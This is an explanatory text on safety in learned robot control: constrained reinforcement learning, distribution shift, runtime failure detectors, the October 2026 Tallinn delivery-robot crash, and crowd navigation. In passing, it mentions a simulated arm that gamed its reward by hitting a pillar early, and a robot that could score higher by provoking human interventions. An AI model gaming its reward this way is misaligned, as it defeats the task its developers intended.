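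Other people are the hardest thing to simulate. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. That works when both drivers have learned the same habit, but a human on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait. Simulated pedestrians who always give way cause a similar problem, because a robot trained with them doesn't need to slow down.

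Gigaflow's pedestrians have a related limitation. They move according to the same equations as its cars, so they can't step sideways. Random reward weights make them behave differently from one another, but they all maximise some version of the same reward, unlike a tourist who stops in the road to take a photograph.

*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can become unpredictable to people and fail to coordinate with them safely. It adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises a related method for keeping the policy close to the recorded driving and stopping it from exploring freely beyond it. Some loss of this freedom may be worth it for a robot among people, but recordings contain few of the dangerous moments that it most needs to practise handling.

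### Setting a limit on expected harm

With an ordinary reward, the developer sets a price for collisions and the amount of risk follows from it. Constrained reinforcement learning works the other way round. The developer sets a limit on risk, and training finds the price:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected reward per episode, meaning one complete attempt. J_C is the expected cost, which could simply be the number of collisions, and d is the limit. A common way to solve this is to combine the two parts using a multiplier, λ (lambda):

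L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η (eta) determines how fast the penalty changes. Suppose the limit d is 0.01 collisions per episode, the policy averages 0.05 and η is 1,000. The penalty for a collision then rises by 40 points. It keeps rising while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is below it. The developer no longer has to guess whether the penalty should be 1,000 points or 20 million.

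The limit can still be far too loose. If an episode is a ten-mile drive, a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode permits one crash every 1,000 miles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 km (about 15,400 miles) in San Francisco. To match that rate, the limit d would have to be about 0.00065. To match the national rate of police-reported crashes, it would have to be about 0.00002.

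Checking such a low limit with an estimate accurate to about 10% takes roughly 100 collisions, which at the national rate means more than 5 million ten-mile episodes. Gigaflow could simulate that distance in half a day, but the accuracy of the result would depend on how realistic its simulated physics and people are.

A policy can also meet a limit on average harm and still be very dangerous in one place. If one episode in a hundred passes a particular school, the policy could hit someone there every time and nobody elsewhere, and still meet a limit of 0.01. Developers can set separate limits for schools or for collisions with pedestrians, but only for dangers they have thought of.

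The limit also applies to the policy at the end of training, and the policy can break it many times before then. In the example above, a batch of 10,000 episodes contains about 500 collisions, which only raise the penalty for a collision by 40 points. If the penalty has to reach several hundred points, training may cause thousands of collisions first. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a pavement. A safety filter that stays on during training can prevent some of them.

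*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), finds limited evidence for safety methods that shape the policy's actions. It also warns against treating better task performance as proof of safety.

### Learning on the physical robot

Some errors in a simulator show up only on the real machine, which is a good reason to continue reinforcement learning there. A policy already trained in simulation can start with much smaller random variations than an untrained one. Training still requires the arrangements Kendall and colleagues had: a person who can stop the machine, a way to return it to a starting position and a way to discard spoiled trials.

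A human intervention can train the policy in two ways. It ends the attempt, so the robot loses the reward it would have earned by continuing. If the person then steers the robot to safety, the recording can also serve as a demonstration for imitation learning. For the first to work, the reward function has to give the robot a lower total when an attempt is cut short. Kendall's car earned points for moving forward, so an intervention left it with fewer. A robot that loses points at every step could score higher by provoking an intervention, much like the simulated arm that learned to hit a pillar early.

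Resetting the robot between attempts can take up much of the working day. A person can steer a small car back into its lane in ten seconds, but lifting a fallen 64.5 kg humanoid may take two people or a hoist. A policy like the one on Tiangong could let the humanoid get up by itself and begin the next attempt.

Several recent humanoid projects train only in simulation. Fu and colleagues, *AdaptManip* and *Now You See That* all report that their policies ran on real robots without further tuning. This protects people and machines from the mistakes a robot makes while exploring, but any remaining errors in the simulator can still cause mistakes when the robot is in use.

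Practice on real robots is also a poor way to learn about rare injuries. The fleet of 4,000 delivery robots in the earlier example averaged one collision every two and a half days. Measuring its risk to within about 10% would take about 250 days and 100 collisions, and finding out whether a new policy had reduced that risk would take longer. A developer who wants to avoid those collisions has to learn from near misses and human interventions, and then show that fewer of them means fewer injuries.

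## How learned behaviour fails in unfamiliar situations

A robot will eventually encounter something that its training did not include, however long that training lasted. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The sim-to-real gap is one example. Other shifts appear after release, such as when snow covers the kerbs or a new type of scooter becomes popular.

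A shift can be just a change in how often familiar situations occur. Suppose a delivery robot misjudges 10% of its encounters with children and 0.1% of those with adults. If one training encounter in 10,000 involves a child, the overall error rate in training is about 0.1%. Outside a school, where one encounter in five involves a child, the same policy misjudges 2.1% of all encounters, about twenty times the training rate.

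### Why the output still looks confident

Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit the training examples, but it does little to determine the outputs for very different inputs. The network still produces an output for these, because it is a calculation that works on any numbers in the right format. If someone fed Kieto's driving network camera images of a kitchen, it would produce driving commands, and nothing in those commands would show that the images were unsuitable.

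Some networks also output probabilities, and these can mislead too. Take a toy classifier that decides whether a pedestrian signal is green from a single feature of the image, x:

P(green) = σ(2x)

Here σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. If x lies between −1 and 1 in all the training images, the classifier's probabilities for them range from 12% to 88%. A strange image with an x of 5 gets 99.995%, a higher probability than any training image gets, even though it is unlike all of them.

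The probabilities of red and green also have to add up to 100%, so none can be assigned to "neither". A developer can add a third category, but it will only work reliably on images similar to its training examples. Real networks use many features, and an unfamiliar image may well get a probability near 50%, but a high probability is still poor evidence that the input is familiar.

### How small errors grow

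A robot's mistakes change what it senses next, whereas a network that mislabels one photograph in a collection doesn't change the next photograph. Suppose a delivery robot has learned from recordings of operators who kept to the middle of the pavement. If it steers slightly too far left, its camera shows the kerb closer than in most of the recordings. The robot has had fewer examples of that view to learn from, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it even closer to the kerb.

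Whether the error grows depends on how the policy responds to it. If xₜ is the robot's distance from the middle and each decision adds a new error e, then

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + e

Suppose e is 1 mm. If a policy removes a tenth of the existing offset at each decision, a is 0.9 and the robot never strays more than 1 cm. If the policy adds a tenth instead, a is 1.1 and the robot is 1.2 metres off after 50 decisions, or five seconds at ten decisions a second. The two policies could score almost equally well on the operators' recordings, because the offset there is always close to zero.

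Mistakes that lead to further mistakes are a bigger problem in long tasks than in short ones. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is ε at every step and, in the worst case, every action after it is also wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is then roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small, compared with εT if mistakes had no effect on later steps. For a 20-second crossing with 200 decisions and an ε of 0.001, the worst case is about 19 wrong actions instead of 0.2. If the crossing takes twice as long, the worst case rises to about 70.

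Errors do not always build up like this. Kieto's policy learned only from demonstrations, yet it drove for hours. Developers can also collect examples of recovery from errors. In a method called DAgger, the learned policy controls the robot and a human supplies the correct actions for the situations the robot gets into. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a variant for cars in which the driver chooses when to take over. Reinforcement learning provides similar experience because the policy has to continue from wherever its mistakes have taken it.

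### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call a robot unpredictable may mean that it acts at random. Many policies draw each action from a probability distribution, so the same image and instruction can lead to different movements. Engineers can check for this by running the policy repeatedly on the same recording. They can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely action, though that action may still be wrong.

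A policy without randomness can be very sensitive to small changes in its input. If a robot crosses whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that the signal is green, a passing headlight that raises the estimate from 49.9% to 50.1% will send it into the road. Engineers can look for this sensitivity by replaying recordings with slightly different brightness or camera angles. Every yes-or-no decision has such a threshold, but a robot can avoid reacting to a brief flash by waiting until the estimate has stayed high for several frames.

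A robot can also behave consistently and still surprise the people around it. If it always pauses two metres before a kerb, its engineers can easily predict the pause, but someone walking close behind may not expect it and may fall over the robot. Replaying recordings will not reveal this problem, because it depends on what people expect.

### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot developed and operated by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in central Tallinn. The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport (TLT), said that the light was red and that the driver of an approaching bus and other road users had confirmed this, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers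 fell. Video from on board shows the bus hitting the robot and pushing it along the road.

TLT reported up to nine injuries, but ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* shows that the number is uncertain. The driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said they did, and the bus continued on its route. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health. By November, Wilkins (2026) had changed "up to nine" to "at least nine" in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

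According to ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, TLT board member Andrei Novikov judged from the video that the driver could have braked even harder, but believed that harder braking would have made the consequences much worse. He also said it was unclear whether the driver could tell at once if the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist.

Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that the robot might have misread the signals because of the darkness and an illuminated billboard behind them. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* also reports him saying that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, making them harder to tell apart. The article mentions a "light sensor" that did not work properly, which could mean a broken part or a camera badly adjusted for the dark.

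None of this shows that a learned component failed. A bright billboard could mislead either a neural network or a hand-written rule that looks for patches of green. If the signals lined up, the software might have correctly recognised a green light but failed to notice that it was for cars. Aaviksoo gave his explanation before Starship had finished its internal investigation.

The explanation also does not account for the bus. Estonian rules require a delivery robot to make sure that a crossing is safe and to give way, however its software interprets the signal. Aaviksoo said that the absence of approaching vehicles might have influenced the robot's decision to cross, but a bus was close enough to hit it. The bus may have been out of view when the robot set off, or the robot may have failed to detect it or misjudged its speed.

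Starship's robots had already crossed the junction successfully more than 4,000 times, according to company figures in Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). The combination of darkness, billboard and viewing angle may have been much rarer, but the total does not separate night crossings from daytime ones. Even 4,000 crossings without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about one in 1,300.

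TLT and Starship also disagreed about what happened next. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," Novikov told ERR, and a TLT spokesperson said that leaving the scene might be an offence. Aaviksoo said that the robot contacted Starship's support team, which had to move it off the road, and that it then waited by the kerb. He said it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, during which the bus left and Starship detected no police or rescue vehicles. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship based its account on telemetry, the data the robot sends back. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the robot could have waited ten minutes and still left before the police arrived.

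Starship redirected its robots away from the junction during the investigation and said that most of the improvements would be to software. Avoiding the junction protects the people who use it, but if the cause was an awkward line of sight to the signals, the robots could have the same problem at other junctions until Starship changes the software.

### Robot arms in changed surroundings

In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately change a robot's surroundings and count the failures. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with vision-language-action policies. These policies build on models trained on images and text, and they turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They have an extra source of distribution shift, because someone may word a familiar request in an unfamiliar way.

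Moving to a new laboratory can be enough to make a learned policy fail. The publicly released version of π0, a policy for controlling robots, did not succeed once in preliminary tests on one team's robot arm. The team then trained it further on 20 demonstrations of picking up and placing objects. A related policy, π0-FAST, completed some tasks without extra training.

For the main test, they ran both policies with changes that included new objects, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm. π0 failed in about 58% of runs and π0-FAST in about 62%. These rates follow from a score called F1, which the paper uses to compare failure detectors:

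F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. A detector that always predicts failure has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the failure rate, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The paper reports an F1 of 0.73 for this detector on the π0 runs, which means about 58% of those runs failed.

The same calculation gives failure rates of 36% for π0 and 71% for another policy, OpenVLA, in simulated tests. The real-robot runs also included new tasks, so lighting and clutter cannot explain all the failures in those runs. To measure the effect of lighting alone, a developer has to repeat the same task and change only the lighting.

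### Detecting a failure as it develops

A policy's output does not show whether the situation is familiar, so developers can add a runtime monitor that repeatedly scores how unusual or risky the current situation or action is. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor alerts someone or stops the robot.

The simplest scores come from the policy itself. For example, a monitor can sample several actions for the same image and measure how much they differ. But Wan and colleagues point out that these scores describe the model and are only indirectly related to task success. If half the demonstrations pass a lamp post on the left and half on the right, the sampled actions will differ even though both routes are safe. The samples will also agree on a wrong action if the policy has learned it firmly.

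Other monitors check explicit requirements, such as the survey's example that a gripper must close within 25 cm of a table. Closing at 10 cm passes by a wide margin, while closing at 30 cm fails. Such a rule is easy to interpret, but it depends on an accurate distance measurement and detects only the failure it was written for. Wan and colleagues conclude from about 150 methods that the fewer resources a judgment needs and the earlier it is made, the less it tends to reveal about the task.

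SAFE, the detector that Rajaprakash and colleagues set out to improve, looks inside the policy. At each step it takes the hidden state, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. A small second network, trained on earlier runs with known outcomes, turns them into a risk score rₜ. The alarm goes off when

rₜ > μₜ + q

The developer sets this threshold using successful runs held out from the second network's training. In a simple version, μₜ is the average score of these runs at step t, and q is a margin that limits false alarms. With 1,000 held-out runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the developer chooses q so that about 50 runs cross the threshold at least once. The target applies to whole runs because a monitor that checked ten times a second, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would go off every two seconds on average.

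This method, called conformal prediction, keeps the false alarm rate near the target only if later runs resemble the held-out ones. The monitor, like the policy, can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a darker room, for example, the risk scores of successful runs might all rise above the threshold, or those of failing runs might drop below it.

SAFECAST tries to prepare the detector for such changes. The researchers add irrelevant objects to scenes, reword instructions and run the policy again. They use the new runs to train the second network and to set the threshold. The table shows the F1 score under changed conditions, averaged over nine threshold settings.

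| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every row, although the gain for simulated OpenVLA is small. On the real arm running π0, both score worse than a detector that predicts failure every time. This is partly because constant alarms do well when more than half of the runs fail, and partly because the scores are averaged over thresholds, including strict ones that rarely trigger an alarm. A developer would choose one threshold, which could do better or worse than the average.

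The paper also scores how well the detectors separate failures from successes across thresholds. SAFECAST raises this score from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the real arm and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These scores are useful only for comparisons within the paper, because always predicting failure scores 0 here, while guessing scores 0.5 on the usual scale. Both measures classify whole runs, so neither shows whether an alarm came early enough to prevent the failure.

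The detectors also performed better when the researchers trained them in simulation and set the threshold with physical runs than when they used only physical runs. This method could let a developer avoid many deliberate failures on a real robot. However, the altered scenes cover only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that works well in the laboratory can be nearly useless on a robot that seldom fails. Let p be the share of runs that fail, R the share of failures that the monitor catches and F the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is correct is

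P(failure | alarm) = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one run in 10,000 fails, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In a million runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. If 58% of runs failed, as with π0 on the real arm, 96% of its alarms would be correct.

The fleet of 4,000 delivery robots in the earlier example takes 400,000 gaps in traffic a day. With the same monitor and failure rate, the fleet would produce about 20,000 false alarms and 36 correct ones a day. The company might accept that if each alarm made a robot slow down for a second before leaving the kerb, but staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms if each one called a human.

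At that failure rate, if the monitor catches 90% of failures, it can raise a false alarm in only about one in 11,000 successful runs for half of its alarms to be correct. Using conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for that false-alarm rate would take at least 11,000 held-out successful runs, in conditions similar to those in which the robot works.

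## Predicting people and moving among them

When a delivery robot travelling at 5 mph and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second head towards each other, the gap between them shrinks by 3.6 metres every second. If the robot reacts only once the person is in its way, it may have too little room to stop or steer aside. Robots therefore estimate where people will be over the next few seconds, which researchers call trajectory prediction.

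### Several possible paths

The simplest forecast assumes that everyone keeps their present velocity v, so that s seconds from now a person will be at

p(t + s) = p(t) + s·v(t)

If a person walking at 1.4 m/s stops suddenly, a forecast that assumes constant velocity is wrong by 2.8 metres after two seconds. Learned forecasters are networks trained on recordings of people or traffic, so they can pick up habits such as slowing down at a kerb.

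A person's past steps don't always show whether they will turn at the next corner. If half the people go straight and half turn right, the average of the two paths runs diagonally across the side street, where hardly anyone walks. Forecasters such as the one in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) therefore produce several plausible paths. The project page *Waymo Motion Forecasting* describes a typical task based on Waymo's public driving data. A network receives one second of a road user's movement, in ten readings, and predicts the next eight seconds as six possible paths, each with a confidence score.

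The probabilities change with every new reading. Suppose 10% of the people walking along a stretch of kerb step off it to cross. If 60% of those who cross slow down first, and 10% of the others slow down too, then seeing someone slow down raises the probability that they will cross from 10% to 40%:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

A robot that repeats this calculation ten times a second can start braking before the person's foot leaves the kerb.

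It also helps to know how wrong the forecasts tend to be. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps a running estimate of the error for each person. The estimate rises by, say, 9 cm each time a forecast misses by more than the estimate, and falls by 1 cm each time it doesn't. These changes balance when one forecast in ten misses by more than the estimate. Unlike the fixed alarm thresholds described earlier, the estimate adapts while the robot is moving. But it needs several readings to adapt, and in the example the paper plots, the first errors after a person came into view were larger than the estimate. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, as one did in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica, the robot has very few readings to work with.

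### The robot changes what it predicts

People in crowds avoid collisions by implicitly cooperating, as Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, point out. When a robot and a woman approach the same doorway, she may go first if the robot slows down and wait if it doesn't. A forecast of her path therefore has to include the robot's own plan:

P(her path | her movements so far, the robot's planned path)

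*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) fitted separate models of human behaviour to encounters in which the robot gave way and encounters in which it ignored the person. Only four people took part, and they knew in advance whether the robot would give way, whereas a stranger on the pavement has to guess.

In *NavThinker* (2026), a learned model predicts what the robot's depth camera would show after different actions, and the navigation policy uses those predictions to choose an action. Waymo uses one component to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories for the car. The company's description does not make clear how much the predictions change with the trajectory being considered.

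### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a planner that ignores this cooperation rates every way forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough, so the robot stops.

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide, each 75 cm from the nearest wall. The planner draws a circle around each person to cover everywhere they might be. Its radius is 0.3 metres for the body plus 0.5 metres for every second into the future. The two circles fill the corridor when their combined width reaches 3 metres:

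4 × (0.3 + 0.5t) = 3, so t = 0.9 seconds

For a robot 50 cm wide, the gap between the circles becomes too narrow even sooner, after 0.4 seconds. If the people are 5 metres away and the distance shrinks by 2 metres a second, they will meet the robot in 2.5 seconds. The planner finds no way past and stops, although the two bodies take up only 1.2 metres of the corridor.

Better forecasts would solve this case, since a planner that knew both people would walk straight on could use the 90 cm between them. They would not help if three people came abreast with their centres a metre apart. The gaps would be 40 cm wide, too narrow for the robot even if it knew where each person would otherwise walk. But one of them would probably move over a little. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues more generally that even perfect forecasts of individuals cannot prevent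 freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a method that forecasts the movements of the robot and the people jointly. When a robot and a person meet in a corridor and the person is equally likely to pass on either side, a planner that forecasts the person separately finds a 50% chance of conflict on each side and rejects both. A joint forecast gives most of the probability to the two combinations in which they pass on opposite sides, so the robot can choose one side and expect the person to take the other.

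Trautman tested robot planners with and without cooperation in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his best cooperative planner did about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often and was also slower. These results may not hold outside this one university dining hall.

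Later methods try to avoid situations where the robot would freeze. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who could cause the robot to halt or oscillate and steers away from them early, though it is meant only for crowds of up to one person per square metre. *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow people who are going its way. An explicit reward for following made training faster, but a policy trained without it eventually learned to follow the crowd too.

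### Learning in a simulated crowd

Crowd-navigation policies usually learn by reinforcement learning in a simulator. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) simulates a robot crossing a 12-metre square among 20 people. Their top speeds range from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and they avoid one another and often change destination without warning. An attempt ends when the robot arrives or hits someone, or after 50 seconds.

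The developer has to decide whether the simulated people also avoid the robot. If they always do, the policy can learn to push through the crowd. Yao and colleagues trained policies under both conditions and tested each policy under both. The table shows the share of attempts that ended in a collision.

| Simulated people in training | Tested with people who avoid the robot | Tested with people who ignore it |
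|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| Ignore the robot | 0.08% | 2.93% |

The policy trained among people who made way for it looked safe until people stopped making way, and then it hit someone in half its attempts. The other policy had fewer collisions whether or not people made way. In real crowds, most people notice a robot, but someone looking at a phone may not.

A robot can also force people out of its way without touching them. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examined SARL, an early learned policy from *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018). SARL had learned that people avoid it. Its journeys were short, but the people around it took longer to reach their destinations than with any other policy compared, a delay that a collision rate does not measure.

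*Diffusion Policies* makes its simulated people ignore the robot so that it cannot benefit from driving aggressively. But in the 2020 comparison, the policy whose robot was invisible to people travelled furthest and took longest, because nobody made room for it. Such a policy may also hesitate in front of people who are waiting for it to go.

### What the scores measure

Researchers usually report how often the robot reaches its destination, how often it hits someone and how often it runs out of time. They also report measures of delay, such as journey time, and of politeness, such as the share of time the robot spends in places people are about to walk through.

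Improving one of these scores can worsen another. Yao and colleagues trained their policy with constrained reinforcement learning, limiting how far the robot could intrude into a zone around each person and their predicted path. Tripling the limit cut the average journey from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but raised the collision rate from 2.8% to 6.2%. Limiting intrusions also worked better than limiting collisions directly, which left a collision rate of 5.7%. An intrusion gives the training algorithm feedback immediately, whereas a collision comes only at the end of an attempt.

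Average journey times can make a policy look better than it is, because researchers often count only successful attempts. If a robot freezes in the densest crowds, the average leaves out its worst journeys. Success rates also depend on how crowded the test is, so *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) trains policies with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3-metre square and tests them with up to 21.

### A comparison with real people

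*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight navigation methods in 320 trials in which a small wheeled robot moved among volunteers in a laboratory. The trials covered eight situations, such as passing in a corridor, crossing paths and meeting somebody at a narrow turn. The robot's top speed was 0.6 m/s, and it received everyone's position from a motion-capture system accurate to about a millimetre, so the trials hardly tested its ability to detect people.

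The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 trials. It ran out of time in 24, hit an object or wall in eight, hit a person in seven and failed in some other way in three. At the narrow turn, one of the more cautious methods failed in four out of five trials because the robot stopped at the corner just as the pedestrian appeared.

The most reliable method was a conventional planner that penalized entering the space in front of people. It succeeded in all 40 trials, but at the 95% confidence level its failure rate could still be as high as 7%. Each method had only five trials per situation, and Trepella and colleagues warn that most of the differences are only tendencies.

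Participants also rated the robot, and their ratings did not depend on distance alone. At the narrow turn, the cautious method kept an average minimum distance of 83 cm and scored 2.4 out of 5 overall, while a method that came within 50 cm but kept moving scored 3.9. Of the differences in ratings, only the one for how natural the movement looked was statistically significant. Scores that count every approach within a fixed distance can also penalise a robot for approaches it cannot avoid. The paper counts anything under 45 cm as intimate space, but a robot 50 cm wide and a person 60 cm wide can be at most 40 cm apart when they pass on a pavement 1.5 metres wide.

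None of the eight methods was a learned policy. Trepella and colleagues intended to include reinforcement learning, but most of the policies trained with social costs failed to generalise to the real world. The published SARL model ran too slowly on the robot's computer, making one decision every two seconds. At top speed, the robot would have travelled 1.2 metres between decisions.

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) tested a real robot in scripted encounters with pedestrians and found that learned policies did better than a conventional planner. The planner ignored how fast people were moving and often reacted late, while two learned policies slowed down or moved aside before the paths crossed. The more reliable of the two had trained among replayed recordings of people, who could not react to the robot. This fits the simulation results of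 Yao and colleagues, but each method had only ten trials per scene.

### People whom forecasts may serve badly

The 30 volunteers in *RESONATE* were between 20 and 40 years old, and most had some familiarity with robots. In one situation, a volunteer deliberately kept blocking the robot from about half a metre away. This was perhaps the closest the trials came to a playful child, but an adult following instructions is easier to predict than a five-year-old. The trials provide no evidence about children, old people or wheelchair users.

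Simulators often leave these groups out as well. Yao and colleagues represent each person as a circle with a radius of 30 to 50 cm. When they let a fifth of the simulated people hurry at up to 2 m/s, faster than anyone in training, the collision rate rose from 2.9% to 12.8%. This shows that a modest change in how some people move can substantially raise the collision rate, though it does not measure the risk to children.

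Sensors can also cause problems. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) explains that many indoor robots have a lidar 10 to 20 cm above the floor, which detects shins but misses the shoes in front of them. A shoe can stick out 20 to 30 cm. The paper's simulator therefore gives each pedestrian two feet that step alternately, and the policy learns to read movement from the legs. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't produce this stepping pattern. The policy might still avoid the chair, since it also trains with ordinary obstacles, but it could misjudge where the chair will go next.

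A blind pedestrian may not know that a robot is approaching and so cannot make way for it. In the table above, this person counts as someone who ignores the robot, and the most dangerous policy for them to meet would be one that expects everyone to step aside. Tu reports in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that Coco has linked its robots to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, and that the robots report obstacles such as badly parked scooters. Tu does not mention any warning about the robots themselves.

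One way to protect people without classifying them is to watch how they move. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) trains a policy to identify and avoid unpredictable pedestrians. It tests the policy partly by adding random noise to simulated people's movements, although the paper acknowledges that real people don't move like that. This approach cannot identify a blind person who walks steadily towards the robot, because that person's movement is predictable.

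Evidence from the street consists mostly of complaints. Critics in Tu's article argue that delivery robots block pavements, especially for wheelchair users. A councillor in Glendale, California, saw a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. But the official in charge of delivery robots in Santa Monica told Tu that complaints there are rare. People who avoid a street because of the robots may never complain, so these reports can't establish how often the robots cause harm.

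### Who should give way

Robots on the pavement are usually supposed to give way to people. Vaglio and colleagues build this rule into their reward function, which encourages the robot to stop and wait when someone is close. *The Biggest Issues With Delivery Robots Are Exactly What You'd Think* (McClure, 2026) reports that robots are supposed to stop for pedestrians, but people say they end up making way for the robots. McClure also reports that more than 20 US states class delivery robots as pedestrians, though this alone does not settle whether the robot or the person has right of way.

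The World Economic Forum opinion article *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* calls the usual rule that robots give way to people inadequate. Its examples are a robot carrying emergency medical supplies, a robotic guide dog and an automated wheelchair whose passenger cannot steer. The article suggests that automated wheelchairs and guide robots should have the same rights as the wheelchairs and dogs they replace. That is a good argument for exceptions where a person depends on the robot, but it does not justify giving priority to robots that deliver food.

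Exceptions are also hard to put into practice. Pedestrians would need to recognise a robot with priority. The article suggests distinctive markings or quiet sounds, but not everyone could see the markings or hear the sounds. A company might exaggerate the urgency of its deliveries to get priority. If the rule depended on who the pedestrian was, the robot would have to recognise age or disability correctly. A robot that always gives way avoids that problem because it treats everyone as someone who may be unable to move aside.

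A robot that stops can still block the way. If a robot 50 cm wide stops in the middle of a 1.5-metre pavement, it leaves 50 cm on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair 70 cm wide. If it pulls over to the edge, it leaves a metre on one side. On a narrower pavement, it may have to reverse to a driveway. Two robots that always give way can also block each other. Tu describes a standoff between two delivery robots in Miami that ended only when one backed out.

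The dispute is partly about whether the robots should be allowed where people walk. A Chicago resident quoted by MyJoyOnline objected to having to dodge a robot on "the one strip reserved for walking", and started a petition to suspend the robots until safety tests are complete. Starship, which supplies robots in Britain, replied that its machines are safe and that perceptions need to change.

In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested a retired professor for blocking a delivery robot (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*). The robot belonged to Avride, a company that regulators have separately criticised for assertive driving. The woman was protesting on behalf of delivery workers and refused a police request to move, according to Mediafax's *Pensionară de 78 de ani, încătușată deoarece a blocat un robot*. We can therefore learn little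 from her arrest about who goes first when a person and a robot meet in ordinary circumstances, but it started a public debate about whether a private company's robots have a right to a clear pavement.

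## Limits on speed, distance and force

A robot can misjudge where someone is going without hurting them if it is slow enough to stop in time, far enough away or too weak to cause an injury. Engineers can calculate these limits on speed, distance and force from physics without knowing what the policy has learned, but they need to know how quickly the robot detects people and how well its brakes work. Safety filters, covered in the next section, enforce the limits while the robot moves.

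### How far a robot travels before it stops

During its reaction time t, a robot moving at speed v covers a distance of vt before the brakes take effect. If the brakes then slow it at a steady rate a, it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). The total is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The table applies this to a car braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The 0.2-second reaction time is an assumption about an automated system. The other two times are rough limits for people, based on Streeter (2026), who writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that people typically respond in less than a second when focused and take up to two seconds when distracted.

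| Reaction time | Stopping distance from 17 mph | Stopping distance from 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5.6 m | 2.3 m |
| 1 s | 11.7 m | 5.9 m |
| 2 s | 19.3 m | 10.4 m |

Slowing from 17 to 10 mph shortens the braking distance by 65% but the distance covered during the reaction time by only 41%. The lower speed therefore reduces total stopping distance by a larger percentage for a driver who reacts quickly than for one who reacts slowly.

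Streeter is head of safety at Serve Robotics, whose delivery robots brake at roughly 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). The company chose that rate to match how pedestrians, bicycles and cars slow down. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a robot braking at this rate needs just under a metre to stop from 5 mph and 4.6 metres from 13 mph.
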